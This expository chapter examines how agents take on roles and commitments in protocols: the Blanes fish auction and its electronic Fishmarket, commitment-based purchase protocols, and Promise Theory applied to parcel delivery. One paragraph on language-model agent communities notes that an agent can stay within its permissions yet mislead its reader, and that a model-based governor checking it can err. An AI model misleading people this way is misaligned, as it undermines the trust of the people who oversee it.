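Both ideas apply to the analyst who has to write the report. He may never have chosen The Coordinator, since using it is part of the job in a company that has adopted it. Winograd points out that a manager does not ask her staff each morning to come to work, because "You're hired" already includes that request for every future morning. Being hired may also commit the analyst to using the program and agreeing to most of the requests that arrive through it. When he selects "Promise", he takes the role of performer, but he may do so because, as his manager's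 subordinate, he has little choice.

The table gives the analyst as many moves as his manager, and either can decline the other's requests. But if she also writes his annual review, declining her requests may hurt him, while she can probably decline his safely. He might have to leave the company to stop using the program, which leaves him the option described in the field reports, where people stay in the system and quietly ignore parts of it. Walch would class that as an action that weakens a protocol system, and she expects participants to revolt eventually if a system forces them in and constrains them too tightly.

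Whether someone agreed freely can depend on dealings outside the protocol. An account of software agents can easily miss this, because its evidence of consent is the messages of a single enactment. When node 42 in the Contract Net refuses a directed award, it gives its reasons and nothing further follows, since the nodes have no other dealings with each other. People nearly always do, so to know whether the analyst promised freely, we would have to know what has happened to others in his office who declined. The same problem arises with a company's bidding program if the company depends on one customer for most of its income. The program is able to refuse that customer's job, but its owner may have set it never to do so.

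## Admission to roles in the electronic fish market

The analyst's employer decided that he would use The Coordinator, whereas buyers at the fish auction in Blanes, a small port on the Catalan coast, choose to take part. The town's fishermen's guild runs the auction under a lease from the government. The guild must admit buyers and sellers before they can trade, and it employs the staff who enforce the rules, so it is an institution in the full sense. In the 1990s a group at Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute built an electronic version in which the traders could be programs. *Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1997) describes both markets.

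### The market in Blanes

In the Blanes fish market, each boat counts as one seller, however many people own it. The crew brings in the catch in boxes, and a member of staff, the admitter, weighs and tags each one. A buyer has to arrange a line of credit backed by a guarantee. For a fishmonger this was usually 300,000 to 500,000 pesetas, Spain's currency before the euro. The buyer then receives a small infrared device with one button. The price of a lot falls on two large display boards until a buyer presses the button and gets the fish at the price shown. Buyers can also see the boards from the bar upstairs and bid from there without the others noticing.

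None of these rules were written down. Noriega worked them out from visits and conversations with the guild's officers, an auctioneer and a buyer. A newcomer could learn them similarly, by watching a few sales before asking for credit. Programs of the 1990s could not learn them this way, so the designers had to write out every rule and decide which ones a machine should apply.

### Moving through the scenes

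Noriega called the electronic version the Fishmarket. It has six staff roles, each with one holder: a market boss, an auctioneer, an admitter and a manager for buyers, and an admitter and a manager for sellers. Outsiders can be buyers or sellers, and they deal only with the staff.

The market's work happens in scenes. A scene is a conversation with a fixed script for particular roles, which different actors can replay, as in a theatre. Buyers and sellers move between rooms to take part in scenes, while the staff stay in place. A buyer first registers with the buyer admitter in the admission room. It then opens a credit line with the buyer manager in the delivery room, bids in the auction hall, and returns to the delivery room to settle its account and collect its goods. A seller registers its goods in one room and collects payment in another.

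The layout enforces some of the rules. A buyer can leave the auction hall only through the delivery room, so it has to clear its account before it leaves the market. Buyers cannot enter or leave the hall while a lot is being bid on. People in Blanes come and go as they like, but Noriega added this restriction to the electronic version for fairness.

### One box of cod

In *Competitive Scenarios for Heterogeneous Trading Agents*, Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues turned the Fishmarket into a test-bed for trading programs and gave the settings for a student tournament. Each program had 50,000 pesetas at the start of an auction. The auctioneer lowered the price by 10 pesetas every second.

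Suppose a box of cod opens at 1,600 under these settings. Nobody bids for twenty seconds. At 1,400, Rosa's program and Jordi's program both bid, so neither gets the cod, and the auctioneer starts again 25% higher, at 1,750. The price falls to 1,440, where Pere's program bids alone. It has only 900 pesetas left, so the buyer manager fines it a quarter of the price, 360, and the auctioneer offers the cod again at 1,800. Rosa's program now has evidence that somebody else would pay 1,400, so it bids a little earlier, at 1,420. It has 20,000 left, so the buyer manager deducts the price at once. The sale has taken about a minute and a half.

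If Pere's program had been down to its last 300 pesetas, it could not have paid the fine, and the auctioneer would have expelled it. Under Noriega's rules the house also keeps whatever credit an expelled buyer has left. If the price had fallen to the seller's reserve without a bid, the auctioneer would have withdrawn the cod. (Blanes has no reserve prices, on the theory that somebody will always buy a box of fish at some price.)

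Programs that reason alike could tie forever, so the rules limit the number of successive ties. Once a lot reaches the limit, which was three in the tournament, the auctioneer picks one of the tied buyers at random. Only the buyer who wins the draw is checked for ability to pay, so a buyer without money could push up a price by tying on purpose. Noriega thinks this unlikely, because the buyer pays a fine whenever it is the only bidder.

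Eleven programs written by students at the Technical University of Catalonia competed in a tournament of 21 auctions. The settings favoured greedy programs, which bought as much as they could as early as possible, and the short intervals worked against programs that took time to deliberate. The tournament shows that programs by different authors can trade under one set of rules. But the software generated the fish at random and there were no sellers, so the tournament doesn't show how well the rules work when sellers are dishonest.

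### Electronic institutions

d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, generalise the fish market into a specification for electronic institutions of any kind. Their other example is a group of friends arranging to see a film. Such an institution needs a shared vocabulary, so that "cod" and "bid" mean the same to everyone. It needs a record of facts about the holders of roles, such as each buyer's credit. It also needs a way to state conditions (a bid counts only if the buyer's credit covers the price) and effects (a sale reduces that credit).

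The designer then writes the scenes and connects them into a network. Some passages between scenes offer agents a choice, while others make them wait for each other. When the market closes, for example, the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators must all arrive before any of them can go. The network also encodes many of the institution's norms, its rules about what agents may and must do. An agent has permission to take any path open to it, and if only one is open, it is in effect obliged to take that one. A buyer who has bought nothing may go straight home after the auction, but one who has bought fish can leave only through the accountant's office.

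The specification also requires that anyone who can enter a scene can eventually leave it. D'Inverno and colleagues show how a designer could use this requirement to catch a faulty auction in which the buyers can leave at the end but the auctioneer never can. Participants may not be able to leave right away, since buyers in their auction must stay until the sale is over. Still, the requirement is a firmer guarantee than FIPA gave the contractor, who had no right to cancel.

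Noriega saw this kind of structure as an alternative to the Contract Net, whose message traffic he thought would clog a network as large as the web. He may be right, but he gives no measurements.

### The governor

When an electronic institution admits an agent, it connects the agent to a governor, a piece of software that relays all messages between the agent and the institution. Agents cannot send messages directly to one another. If an agent bids before the auctioneer has named a price, the governor does not pass on the bid, and the state of the auction does not change.

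The Fishmarket had an early form of governor called a remote control. It accepted three kinds of message from a buyer: a request for admission with a name and password, a bid, and a notice that the buyer was leaving. It delivered sixteen kinds to the buyer, including new prices and expulsions. The governor needs no access to an agent's beliefs or intentions. A badly written program can keep sending nonsensical messages without disrupting the sale.

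### What a role does to its holder

In the model of d'Inverno and colleagues, a newly arrived agent has the role of guest. It names the roles it wants, and the institution checks its credentials before letting it fill them.

A role gives its holder new powers. A buyer can buy cod by bidding, while a guest cannot bid. Holding one role can also rule out others. For example, an auctioneer may not be a buyer or a seller in the same auction. Taking a role also gives the institution power over the holder. The institution may read and change the facts it records about each role's holder, so when the auctioneer declares a sale, the buyer's credit falls without any further act by the buyer. A buyer in the Fishmarket has therefore already let the house take the money, whereas the winner of lot 12 undertook to pay and could still default.

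Noriega defines a role as a set of rules that an agent is "supposed to comply with". This definition allows for an agent that does not comply, and the designer has to decide how much noncompliance to prevent.

### Blocking or punishing

The three versions of the market differ in how they handle a bid that the buyer cannot pay. In Blanes, the button does not work once the price is above the buyer's remaining credit. The Fishmarket accepts the bid, checks it and fines the buyer. In the auction that d'Inverno and colleagues specify, the system discards the bid and the sale continues.

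Blocking inconveniences everybody else the least. The Fishmarket let Pere's program make its mistake, so the other buyers had to sit through the whole descent from 1,800. Blocking also treats everyone alike. In Blanes the system detects ties and raises the price by a fixed 20%, so no buyer can persuade the auctioneer to waive the increase.

However, a block can also stop a move that everyone involved would welcome. The buyer who has just run out of credit may be the one who would pay most for the next lot, in which case the seller loses too. Blanes therefore lets a buyer ask for more credit in the middle of a round. The auctioneer consults the office, which checks the buyer's record. If the record is good, the auctioneer sells the lot again by voice. d'Inverno and colleagues report a general form of this argument from researchers who want agents to be able to break norms and face the consequences,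 which the researchers point out is how ordinary law works. They argue that an agent may sometimes do more for the common goal by breaking a norm than by keeping it.

Blocking cannot prevent an offence that is not a message. When fishermen sold by the basket, they put the best-looking fish on top and the worse ones underneath. To counter this, the admitter at Blanes now inspects every box, the auctioneer can split a lot of uneven quality, and a buyer who finds a trick can get a refund. Each defence takes more of the market's time than the one before, and Noriega concedes that a seller who cares little about reputation may still try to cheat. The rule against selling fish outside the market is even weaker. A fisherman who obeys it pays 14% in tax and 2% in commission, and the market leaves enforcement to the tax inspectors.

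A designer can block a bid made out of turn, but has to rely on inspection and penalties to deal with bad fish. An electronic market needs both kinds of control, and the governor provides only the first.

Another argument for breakable norms, that autonomy is pointless for an agent that cannot disobey, seems too strong, since a chess program that rejects illegal moves still leaves the players plenty to decide. But if the governor would have blocked any bid made out of turn, a bid made in turn is no evidence of good faith, just as "accept" is no evidence of agreement from a program that can give no other answer.

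The choices that matter are whether to enter the market on these terms and, once inside, whether to bid. For the buyers in Blanes, these choices are probably enough to count as agreement, because buyers apply for the role and can use Barcelona's wholesale market, little more than an hour away by car, if they dislike the terms. Noriega reports that the fishermen in the guild have no real second market for their catch, so a seller's consent to the rules is weaker than a buyer's, although both face the same rules at the auction.

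### Agents with goals of their own

An agent can also obey every rule and still serve its role badly. The auctioneer in Blanes is supposed to get good prices for the fishermen, and he controls the pause between lots. If he had a friend among the buyers, he could start a lot while the friend's rivals were looking elsewhere. A rule that auctioneers may not be buyers would not prevent this.

d'Inverno and colleagues leave agents' goals out of their model, because the institution has no way of knowing them. They assume only that participants are willing and able to follow the rules. Mehdi Dastani, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum took up the problem directly in their work on role assignment in open agent societies, where an agent's own goals may conflict with those of its role. Virginia Dignum has also used contracts for role-taking. As d'Inverno and colleagues describe it, a later model from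 the Dignums' group, OMNI, makes the goals of the institution and of the individual agents central and builds each scene around a collective goal.

A contract could do some things that a governor cannot, because its terms can vary from one role holder to the next. The house could require the owner of an auctioneer program to disclose any interest in the fish, or to accept a lower fee if prices fall below those in Barcelona. The second term is better because the house can check it. If the owner conceals an interest, the contract gives the house someone to hold responsible but does not help it discover the concealment.

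### Who watches the market

In Blanes the market boss can overrule the admitter and the auctioneer, and the guild's council has a say in policy and disputes. The public may watch, and Noriega regards the bystanders as witnesses to the sales. But the guild is the sellers' organisation, and its auctioneers use their discretion to get higher prices. Noriega replies that buyers pay more readily in a market they trust, so it is in the guild's interest to treat them fairly. That is plausible where buyers can go elsewhere.

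The electronic version leaves the staff much less discretion. Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues also added a tool that records every message so that someone can replay an auction. This is an improvement on a fish hall, provided that someone other than the house can see the record. This access matters because, under Noriega's accounting rules, fines go into the house's own income, so the house profits when it decides that a buyer can't pay. The governors also belong to the house, and if one of them dropped a valid bid, the buyer might have trouble proving that it had sent one.

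The software for building electronic institutions checks some of the properties in the specification beforehand, but d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot prove automatically that a finished institution has all of them.

### Communities of AI agents

Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, propose something similar for AI agents built on language models, which would be useful because today's agent protocols cover little about membership. They start from an international standard for describing large distributed systems and the organisations that run them. In what they call an agentic community, a role can be filled by a simple program built on a language model, a more independent AI agent or a person. The role comes with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, which its holder receives as tokens called burdens, permits and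 embargoes. An agent can pass an obligation on to another agent, and the tokens record the chain of delegation. All the members may be software, but it must be possible to trace what the community does to the parties ultimately responsible. The credit line serves this purpose in Blanes, where it establishes whom to charge before anybody bids.

The evidence so far is thin. Milosevic and Rabhi test the framework on one case, a system for matching patients to clinical trials, and prove that its design has certain safety properties and limits on authority. Such a proof can show that only an authorised agent can approve a match, but not that the agent approves good matches. Milosevic and Rabhi also point to companies in mining, oil and gas, and manufacturing that have improved their operations with systems of several AI agents under formal governance, but the improvements may have come from the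 agents rather than the governance.

Language models also make messages harder for the governor to check. A buyer in the Fishmarket could send three kinds of message, and the house could check a bid by comparing two numbers. An agent that writes free text can stay within its permissions and still mislead its reader. To catch that, a governor would have to judge what the text means, probably with another language model, which can also make mistakes.

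## Roles as commitments in a purchase

Every bid in the electronic fish market passes through the house, which can block it or take the buyer's money. Someone who buys a book online may have no such house between her and the seller. Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University has worked on protocols for this situation since the 1990s, later with Amit Chopra of Lancaster University and other colleagues. Their theory has a layer of meaning and a layer of operation. The first defines what an actor owes, and to whom, after sending a message, and the second defines what the actor has to know before it can send the message.

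Their usual example is a purchase. Alice wants a copy of *Brave New World*, and a bookseller called EBook sells it for $12.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was an early language for software agents from a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. An agent could "tell" another agent only what it believed, and the other agent would then believe it too. This works when one team writes all the agents and none gains by deceiving the others. Even then, designers found it hard to choose between KQML's message types. Many sent everything as a "tell" and put the real meaning in the contents, in a form that other teams' agents could not interpret.

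FIPA's language for agents has a more careful logic of belief and intention, but it has the same problem. In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2011) imagine a merchant who tells a customer that her parcel will arrive on Wednesday, but it doesn't. The merchant may have believed what it told her, lied, or been unsure and wanted to close the sale. The customer could find out only by auditing the merchant's databases, which sometimes happens in legal cases but hardly ever over a late parcel. So she cannot tell whether the merchant broke FIPA's rules, and knowing that it was sincere would not speed up the delivery.

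Chopra and Singh conclude that the formal definitions give FIPA's standards "a veneer of rigor" and that nobody uses the definitions in working systems. Developers do use FIPA's conversation patterns, such as its version of the Contract Net.

### Commitments

In this theory, a commitment has four parts and is written C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition is met. EBook's offer creates C(EBook, Alice, $12, *Brave New World*), which commits EBook to sending Alice the book if she pays $12. Anyone who has seen the offer knows that this commitment exists, whatever EBook believed or intended when it sent it.

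| What happens | Who does it | Effect in Alice's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Create | debtor | EBook offers the book for $12 |
| Detach | whoever makes the condition true | Alice pays, and EBook now owes her the book unconditionally |
| Discharge | debtor | EBook sends the book and owes nothing more |
| Cancel | debtor | EBook withdraws, and the commitment ends without the book |
| Release | creditor | Alice turns the offer down, and EBook is free |
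| Delegate | debtor | another bookseller becomes the one who owes Alice the book |
| Assign | creditor | Alice passes her claim to a friend, and EBook now owes the friend |

Without limits on cancelling, a debtor could escape any commitment by announcing that it no longer holds. Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, note that a debtor who cancels usually creates another commitment to make up for it, and that each field may restrict cancelling in its own way. Chopra and Singh offer a standard pattern in which the merchant makes a second commitment in advance that applies if the first is broken. For example, the merchant commits to a discount on the next purchase if the customer pays for an item and doesn't get it. This partly serves the purpose of an exit penalty in a levelled commitment contract, but the merchant can break the second commitment too. Chopra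 and Singh accept that at some level the only recourse is to the courts or another authority that governs the deal.

Under Yolum and Singh's definition of delegation, a debtor can transfer its commitment to another agent without anyone's consent, and its own commitment ends. If EBook delegated Alice's order to a rival, BookWorld, then BookWorld would owe her a book without having done anything, and she would lose the debtor she chose. Chopra and Singh treat the first result as a design error, because no agent should be able to commit another. They would have BookWorld agree beforehand to accept such orders, then make its own commitment to Alice when EBook instructs it to. Their definition of delegation requires only that the new commitment come into force, so EBook could also remain responsible, and neither definition requires Alice's consent.

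### The purchase, message by message

Chopra and Singh define five messages by their effect on commitments. An offer creates the merchant's commitment, an acceptance creates the customer's, and a rejection releases the merchant. "Deliver" declares that the goods have arrived, and "pay" declares that the money has been paid.

| After this message | EBook owes Alice | Alice owes EBook |
|---|---|---|
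| EBook offers | the book, if she pays $12 | nothing |
| Alice accepts | the book, if she pays $12 | $12, if she gets the book |
| Alice pays | the book | nothing |
| EBook delivers | nothing | nothing |

If EBook delivers before Alice pays, the third row changes to show that Alice owes $12 and EBook owes nothing. Both orders are correct because the definitions specify what each message does, not when to send it. An ordinary script for the same sale might require delivery before payment. A customer who paid early, perhaps to include the expense in this year's tax return, would then break the protocol even though nobody would object to the early payment.

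In the second row of the table, each party owes something only if the other performs, so if both wait, neither has broken a commitment and no sale takes place. To prevent this, a designer has to give one of them an unconditional duty. Deadlines help with a related problem, since without one a debtor can always say that it will deliver eventually. Cupid, a later language for commitments, includes deadlines. In one example, the buyer's acceptance commits her to pay within three days of delivery if the seller delivers within three days of the acceptance. Cupid translates such commitments into database queries, so a seller can list overdue customers.

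Yolum and Singh applied the idea to NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods over the internet. NetBill has eight steps. The customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, and the merchant delivers the goods in encrypted form. The customer then sends an electronic payment order. The merchant forwards the order with the decryption key to an intermediary, which has the bank move the money and returns a receipt containing the key. In the last step the merchant passes the receipt to the customer, who can finally open the goods. (Yolum and Singh leave out the banking and assume that a merchant with a payment order gets paid.)

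The steps protect both sides, but they rule out a good deal of normal commerce. Yolum and Singh list four cases that the fixed sequence cannot handle:

- A merchant advertises by sending a quote that nobody asked for.
- A customer accepts without asking the price, because the need is urgent or the sum is trivial.
- A merchant sends the goods before any acceptance, as software companies do with trial versions.
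- A customer sends the payment order straight to the bank, which then becomes responsible for getting the money to the merchant.

Once each message has a meaning, a program can start from any of these points and work out who owes what and which messages would settle each commitment. Yolum and Singh do this with the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about which events start and end a state of affairs. EBook's debt to Alice, for instance, starts when she pays and ends when EBook delivers. A run of the protocol is complete when no unconditional commitment is outstanding. If it stops earlier, that is evidence that somebody has defaulted. For agents too simple to reason this way, the designer can compile the definitions into an ordinary table of states and moves.

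In the trial version, the customer owes nothing when goods arrive that she did not request, because only she can create her own commitments. Instead of a commitment to pay, the merchant relies on her being unable to keep using the goods after the trial period unless she pays.

### What a sender has to know

Commitments settle what Alice owes once she has accepted, but not whether she and EBook are referring to the same order. If she buys two books at $12 each and a payment of $12 arrives, EBook has to know which book it is for. *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Singh, 2011) proposed a protocol language for this problem called BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language. A BSPL protocol specifies what information each message needs and adds, and any order follows from that, whereas most protocol languages specify the order of the messages directly.

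Flexible Purchase, an example that Chopra and colleagues use to present their software, has a buyer, a seller and three messages.

| Message | Sender | "In": the sender must already know | "Out": the sender supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | buyer | nothing | ID, item |
| Shipment | seller | ID, item | status |
| Payment | buyer | ID, item | paid |

"In" means the value must already appear in the sender's own record of messages sent and received. "Out" means it must not appear there yet. The sender sets it by sending the message, and nobody can change it afterwards. The enactment is complete when ID, item, status and paid all have values.

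The ID is the key that distinguishes one purchase from another. Alice can request *Brave New World* under ID 1 and *Dune* under ID 2, and a payment under ID 1 is for *Brave New World*. If a shipment under ID 1 listed *Dune*, the request and the shipment would give different values for the same item, which the protocol forbids. The key also supports the layer of commitments. When Alice has accepted two offers, it determines which of her debts a payment discharges.

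Once Alice has sent her request, she knows the ID and the item, which is all she needs to pay. Once EBook has received the request, it knows the same two things and can ship. Neither needs anything further from the other, so the payment and the parcel may cross in transit. If the payment arrives before the request, EBook learns the ID and the item from the payment and can ship at once. A duplicate message does no harm because it adds no information. The protocol therefore works over a network that loses and reorders messages, provided that the agents resend the important ones.

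Sellers who want a fixed order can add a requirement. If "paid" became an "in" for Shipment, EBook could not ship until it had been paid. Singh compares fast-food restaurants, where people pay first, with traditional ones, where they pay at the end. A shop that sells alcohol could make proof of age an "in" for the sale.

### Twelve runs checked as one

A designer can check whether a protocol is safe and live before anyone writes an agent. It is safe if no enactment can give two values to the same piece of information, and live if every enactment can be completed.

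In Flexible Purchase, each of the three messages is sent once and received once, and these six events can occur in twelve different orders. The differences between these orders don't matter. EBook may send the book before or after it receives Alice's payment, but the same messages go out with the same contents, and no order rules out a move that another would have allowed. Tango, the group's checking tool, therefore checks only one order, examining 7 paths instead of 40. The reduction makes little difference here, but in larger protocols the number of possible runs can grow exponentially.

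Chopra and colleagues also give a faulty version whose only change is that Shipment supplies "paid" instead of "status". Suppose Alice sends her request and pays at once, and EBook receives both messages. To ship, EBook would have to supply a value for "paid", but it already knows one, so it cannot send the shipment. Alice has nothing left to send, so the two are deadlocked and "status" will never get a value.

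A different run violates the other property. If EBook ships while Alice's payment is still in transit, she and EBook have each supplied a value for "paid". There are then two records of whether Alice has paid for the book, and the protocol has no rule for choosing between them. Tango finds both faults and prints a run that leads to each. An error like this is easy to overlook in a prose description, where "the seller confirms shipment and payment" would read naturally.

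At run time, each agent has an adapter that records its messages and offers it only those it could legally send now, like partly completed forms. The agent's own code decides which forms to complete. For example, a buyer's agent might pay at five o'clock every day for whatever has arrived. The adapter resembles the governor in the fish market, but it belongs to the agent's own side, so Alice does not have to trust the seller or a market to relay her messages.

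No adapter can determine why a payment to EBook is missing, because a lost message looks the same from EBook's side as one Alice never sent. Another of the group's tools lets a seller's agent send a reminder every day until it is paid or has sent five, after which people have to handle the matter.

### Learning who holds which role

BSPL did not specify how Alice and EBook became buyer and seller. *Pippi* (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2022) fills this gap with metaprotocols, protocols whose messages concern the roles of another protocol. Its example is a court wedding with two spouses, a judge and a witness.

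One partner proposes a wedding ceremony and names the role each of them would hold in it, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Christie and colleagues distinguish accepting, which is an agreement to go through the ceremony, from committing to the marriage, which happens later with the vows. Similarly, a customer who agrees to negotiate in a shop has agreed to be the buyer in a protocol but does not yet owe anything.

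Christie and colleagues also give a procedure that generates the invitations from the protocol. It finds who sends messages to whom, then spreads invitations outwards from one chosen agent. Each agent invites the agents it will deal with and tells them about the contacts they share. In the wedding, the proposer invites the partner and the judge, and the judge invites the witness. Inviting everyone takes roughly one message per role. The witness needs to know only how to approve or object.

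With late binding, some roles can stay empty until somebody has to fill them. A customer's bank, for example, joins a purchase only when the customer decides to pay. Notifying the bank each time she considered buying something would expose her habits and waste the bank's resources.

However, the generated invitations don't include a way to reply. The judge and the witness learn which roles they hold, and the protocol then treats the roles as filled. They have been assigned the roles without agreeing to them, unless the first message they send in the role counts as acceptance. The proposed spouse has explicit "accept" and "reject" replies because a designer wrote them in. A designer who relies on the generated invitations should probably add these replies for everyone invited.

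### Who answers for the messages

Most of the actors that send these messages are software, but software cannot owe anyone $12. In *From Social Machines to Social Protocols*, Chopra and Singh (2016) hold only principals accountable. A principal adopts a role and can use any software to play it. They point out that a patient can sue the nurse or the manufacturer, but not the needle.

Their example is a protocol for vaccination records. A school that registers with the health commission commits to asking for the records of every child who enrols, and authorises the commission to audit it. A parent, Alessia, who registers her child commits to supplying the records on request or providing a doctor's exemption. In both cases, the message that enters a party into the role also creates its duties.

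In the simpler purchase, holding the role of buyer does not oblige Alice to do anything, and she incurs a debt only when she accepts an offer. By taking the role, she agrees only to what its messages mean, so she can no longer send "accept" and claim that she was just showing interest. This is less than Hardimon means by role obligations, but it makes her later commitments possible.

Suppose Alessia's software ignores all requests from schools. Chopra and Singh hold that she is still committed, because her commitment follows from the messages and not from her intentions or her code. By the same rule, the collector whose faulty program bid £3,000 instead of £300 would owe £3,000 unless the auction house released her, because the program's bid counts as hers.

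That answer is clear, but it means a person can acquire a commitment without deciding anything and so, on Gilbert's account, without agreeing to it.

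## Roles as promises in a parcel delivery

In Promise Theory, which Mark Burgess proposed in 2004, a promise is only an actor's statement of what it intends to do, so a message cannot put Alice in debt. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) restates the theory for people, machines and AI systems that work together, using the example of a customer who orders a book online from a seller that relies on a courier.

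The theory rests on the premise that no actor can make a promise on behalf of another. Burgess means this as a fact about what each actor can control. EBook can tell Alice that the courier will come on Wednesday, but only the courier can drive the van. EBook can promise only to hire a courier and ask it to come on Wednesday. Chopra and Singh accept a similar rule, since they rejected a form of delegation that let one bookseller create an obligation for another.

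### The data-centre origin

Burgess arrived at the premise through CFEngine, software for managing the computers in data centres, which he began in 1993. Administrators usually sent commands to the machines from outside, often without knowing each machine's condition. Each machine runs its own copy of CFEngine, which compares the machine's state with a description of the desired state and repairs any difference. *Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory*, on Burgess's website, likens the description to a picture of a cake rather than a recipe.

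The repairs must be convergent, meaning that they bring a machine to the promised state from any other state and change nothing if it is already there. For example, the software can safely apply a rule that a file should contain a certain line any number of times, but a command to add the line leaves two copies if it runs twice.

Facebook and LinkedIn built their data centres with CFEngine, which shows that machines can maintain themselves on a large scale. This is weaker evidence for a general theory of cooperation, because a data-centre machine has no interests of its own and its operator writes the policy it follows.

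### Offers, acceptances and impositions

Burgess writes an offer as +b, a promise to provide b, and an acceptance as −b, a promise to take b. Something passes between two actors only if both make and keep their promises, and what passes is the overlap between the offer and the acceptance. If a courier offers to deliver between noon and six, and Alice accepts deliveries between four and eight, the overlap is four to six.

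An actor can offer more than it has. *Promise Theory* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019), the main textbook, gives the example of an employer that promises ten parking spaces to twenty employees. This causes trouble only if more than ten of them want to park at once. Contractors take the same risk when they bid for more jobs than they can do.

A conditional promise, written b|c, is a promise to do b if c happens. Burgess does not count it as complete until the promiser also promises to obtain c. EBook's promise that Alice will have the book if a courier delivers it gives her little assurance unless EBook also promises to use a courier. If two promises depend on each other, as payment and shipment did in Alice's purchase, one party again has to go first and take the risk.

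An imposition is an attempt to make another actor do something without its prior consent, like throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it. Orders, requests and laws are all impositions. The *Frequently Asked Questions* predict that actors will honour at most half of impositions on time, but up to 100% of promises. They give no data for this, and the prediction is hard to test because Burgess can count every order that works as a kept promise. If a driver obeys a dispatcher's order, for example, he can explain the obedience by the driver's earlier promise to take orders.

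### Roles without a designer

In FIPA's standards and in BSPL, a designer defines the roles, and actors then fill them. In Promise Theory, an observer works out the roles from the promises that actors have made, so anyone who promises to collect and deliver parcels is a courier.

Bergstra and Burgess describe three ways of holding a role:

- Actors hold a role by association if they make the same promise, as all web servers do.
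- They hold one by cooperation if they promise each other to coordinate, as members of a team do.
- An actor holds a role by appointment if others make the same promise to it. Pop stars hold theirs because fans promise to follow them, whether or not the star knows.

On most accounts it would be odd to say that the star had agreed to anything. The theory does not require the star to agree, because a role brings no duties beyond what its holder has promised.

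Following a leader is a promise made by the follower. The leader may be a person, a rule or a trail left by ants. Bergstra and Burgess list four promises behind authority over others: the followers offer a mandate, the leader accepts it, the leader issues decisions on condition of having the mandate, and the followers accept the decisions. On this account, the analyst who received his manager's requests through The Coordinator had subordinated himself voluntarily, but only in the sense that nobody else could fully determine what he did, however much pressure he was under. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, holds that subordination requires consent even under threat of force.

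Gilbert says something similar about Ben, who agrees to marry at gunpoint, but she requires that Ben decided to agree. Promise Theory does not require a decision. In its terms, a door handle promises by its shape to open a door, and a resistor promises its resistance through its coloured bands. A scallop larva that anchors itself to a collector would also be keeping a promise. The notation covers both people and objects, but it cannot distinguish an actor that undertakes a role from one that merely does what the role requires.

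### Eight promises for one courier

Suppose Alice orders *Brave New World* and EBook uses one courier. Burgess lists four offers, each with an acceptance.

| Offer | Matching acceptance |
|---|---|
| EBook to Alice: you will have the book, if the courier delivers it | Alice will take the book on those terms |
| EBook to the courier: I will hand you the book | The courier will take it |
| The courier to EBook: I will deliver it to Alice | EBook will use the courier's service |
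| The courier to Alice: I will deliver the book, if EBook hands it to me | Alice will take it from the courier |

The simpler arrangement, which Bergstra and Burgess call "fire and forget", includes no promises about the final outcome. EBook tells the courier to take the parcel, the courier tells Alice to take it, and each recipient only has to agree to receive it, for a total of four messages. If the parcel disappears on the way, someone has to notice and give a new order.

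The eight promises instead describe a state to maintain, as CFEngine's policy does. EBook has promised that Alice will have the book, not just that it will send one. If the first copy disappears, the promise still holds and EBook should send another. Under Burgess's rule for such arrangements, the failure of one promise doesn't cancel any other.

### Twenty promises for three couriers

Suppose a van firm collects the book, a haulier carries it across the country, and a local rider brings it to Alice's door. Burgess's pattern then needs ten offers.

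| From | To | Offer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBook | Alice | You will have the book, if the van firm, the haulier and the rider all do their parts | 3 |
| EBook | van firm | I will hand you the book | 0 |
| van firm | EBook | I will carry it, if the haulier takes it on and the rider delivers it | 2 |
| van firm | Alice | I will carry it, if I get it from EBook, the haulier takes it on and the rider delivers it | 3 |
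| van firm | haulier | I will hand you the book, if I get it from EBook | 1 |
| haulier | van firm | I will carry it, if the rider delivers it | 1 |
| haulier | Alice | I will carry it, if EBook and the van firm pass it on and the rider delivers it | 3 |
| haulier | rider | I will hand you the book, if EBook and the van firm pass it on | 2 |
| rider | haulier | I will deliver the book | 0 |
| rider | Alice | I will deliver it, if EBook, the van firm and the haulier pass it on | 3 |

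The recipient of each offer also promises to accept it, so there are twenty promises in all.

### Where the square comes from

Burgess concludes that the number of promises needed for fully promised delivery grows with the square of the number of couriers, N. Bergstra and Burgess give this number as 4N(N + 1). For one courier the formula correctly gives 8. For three it gives 48, but their own list for three couriers, which is the same as the one above, has 20.

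The formula is wrong because each additional courier adds only three offers: one to Alice, one to hand over the book, and one to assure the previous party that it will travel on. With acceptances, that makes six promises per courier and a total of 6N + 2, which grows in proportion to N. (Burgess's shorthand for a conditional promise hides the extra promise to obtain the condition. Writing these out raises the total for one courier from 8 to 10, but the growth is still proportional.)

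The number of conditions grows with the square of N. Alice receives N + 1 offers, each of which depends on N other parties, which makes N(N + 1) conditions. The offers between the seller and the couriers contain another N(N − 1), so the total is 2N².

Burgess thinks that when there is very little trust, every party needs to promise every other to play its part. The number of promises then also grows with the square of N, because each of the N + 2 parties makes an offer to the N + 1 others.

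| Couriers | Fire and forget | Burgess's pattern | Conditions in its offers | Every party promises every other | 4N(N + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 40 | 48 |
| 10 | 22 | 62 | 200 | 264 | 440 |

So the claim holds for the work of understanding the chain, but not for the number of promises in his pattern. Computers can easily exchange 62 short messages, but a customer checking a chain of ten couriers would have to follow eleven promises with ten conditions each. Hardly anyone does this, and Burgess observes that people usually choose to trust the seller when checking becomes too much work.

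His pattern also requires EBook to trust the van firm. EBook learns what the haulier and the rider have promised only through the van firm, and it could not tell if the van firm misreported those promises. Each later courier could make a promise directly to EBook. That would add two promises per courier, counting EBook's acceptance, so the total would still grow in proportion to N.

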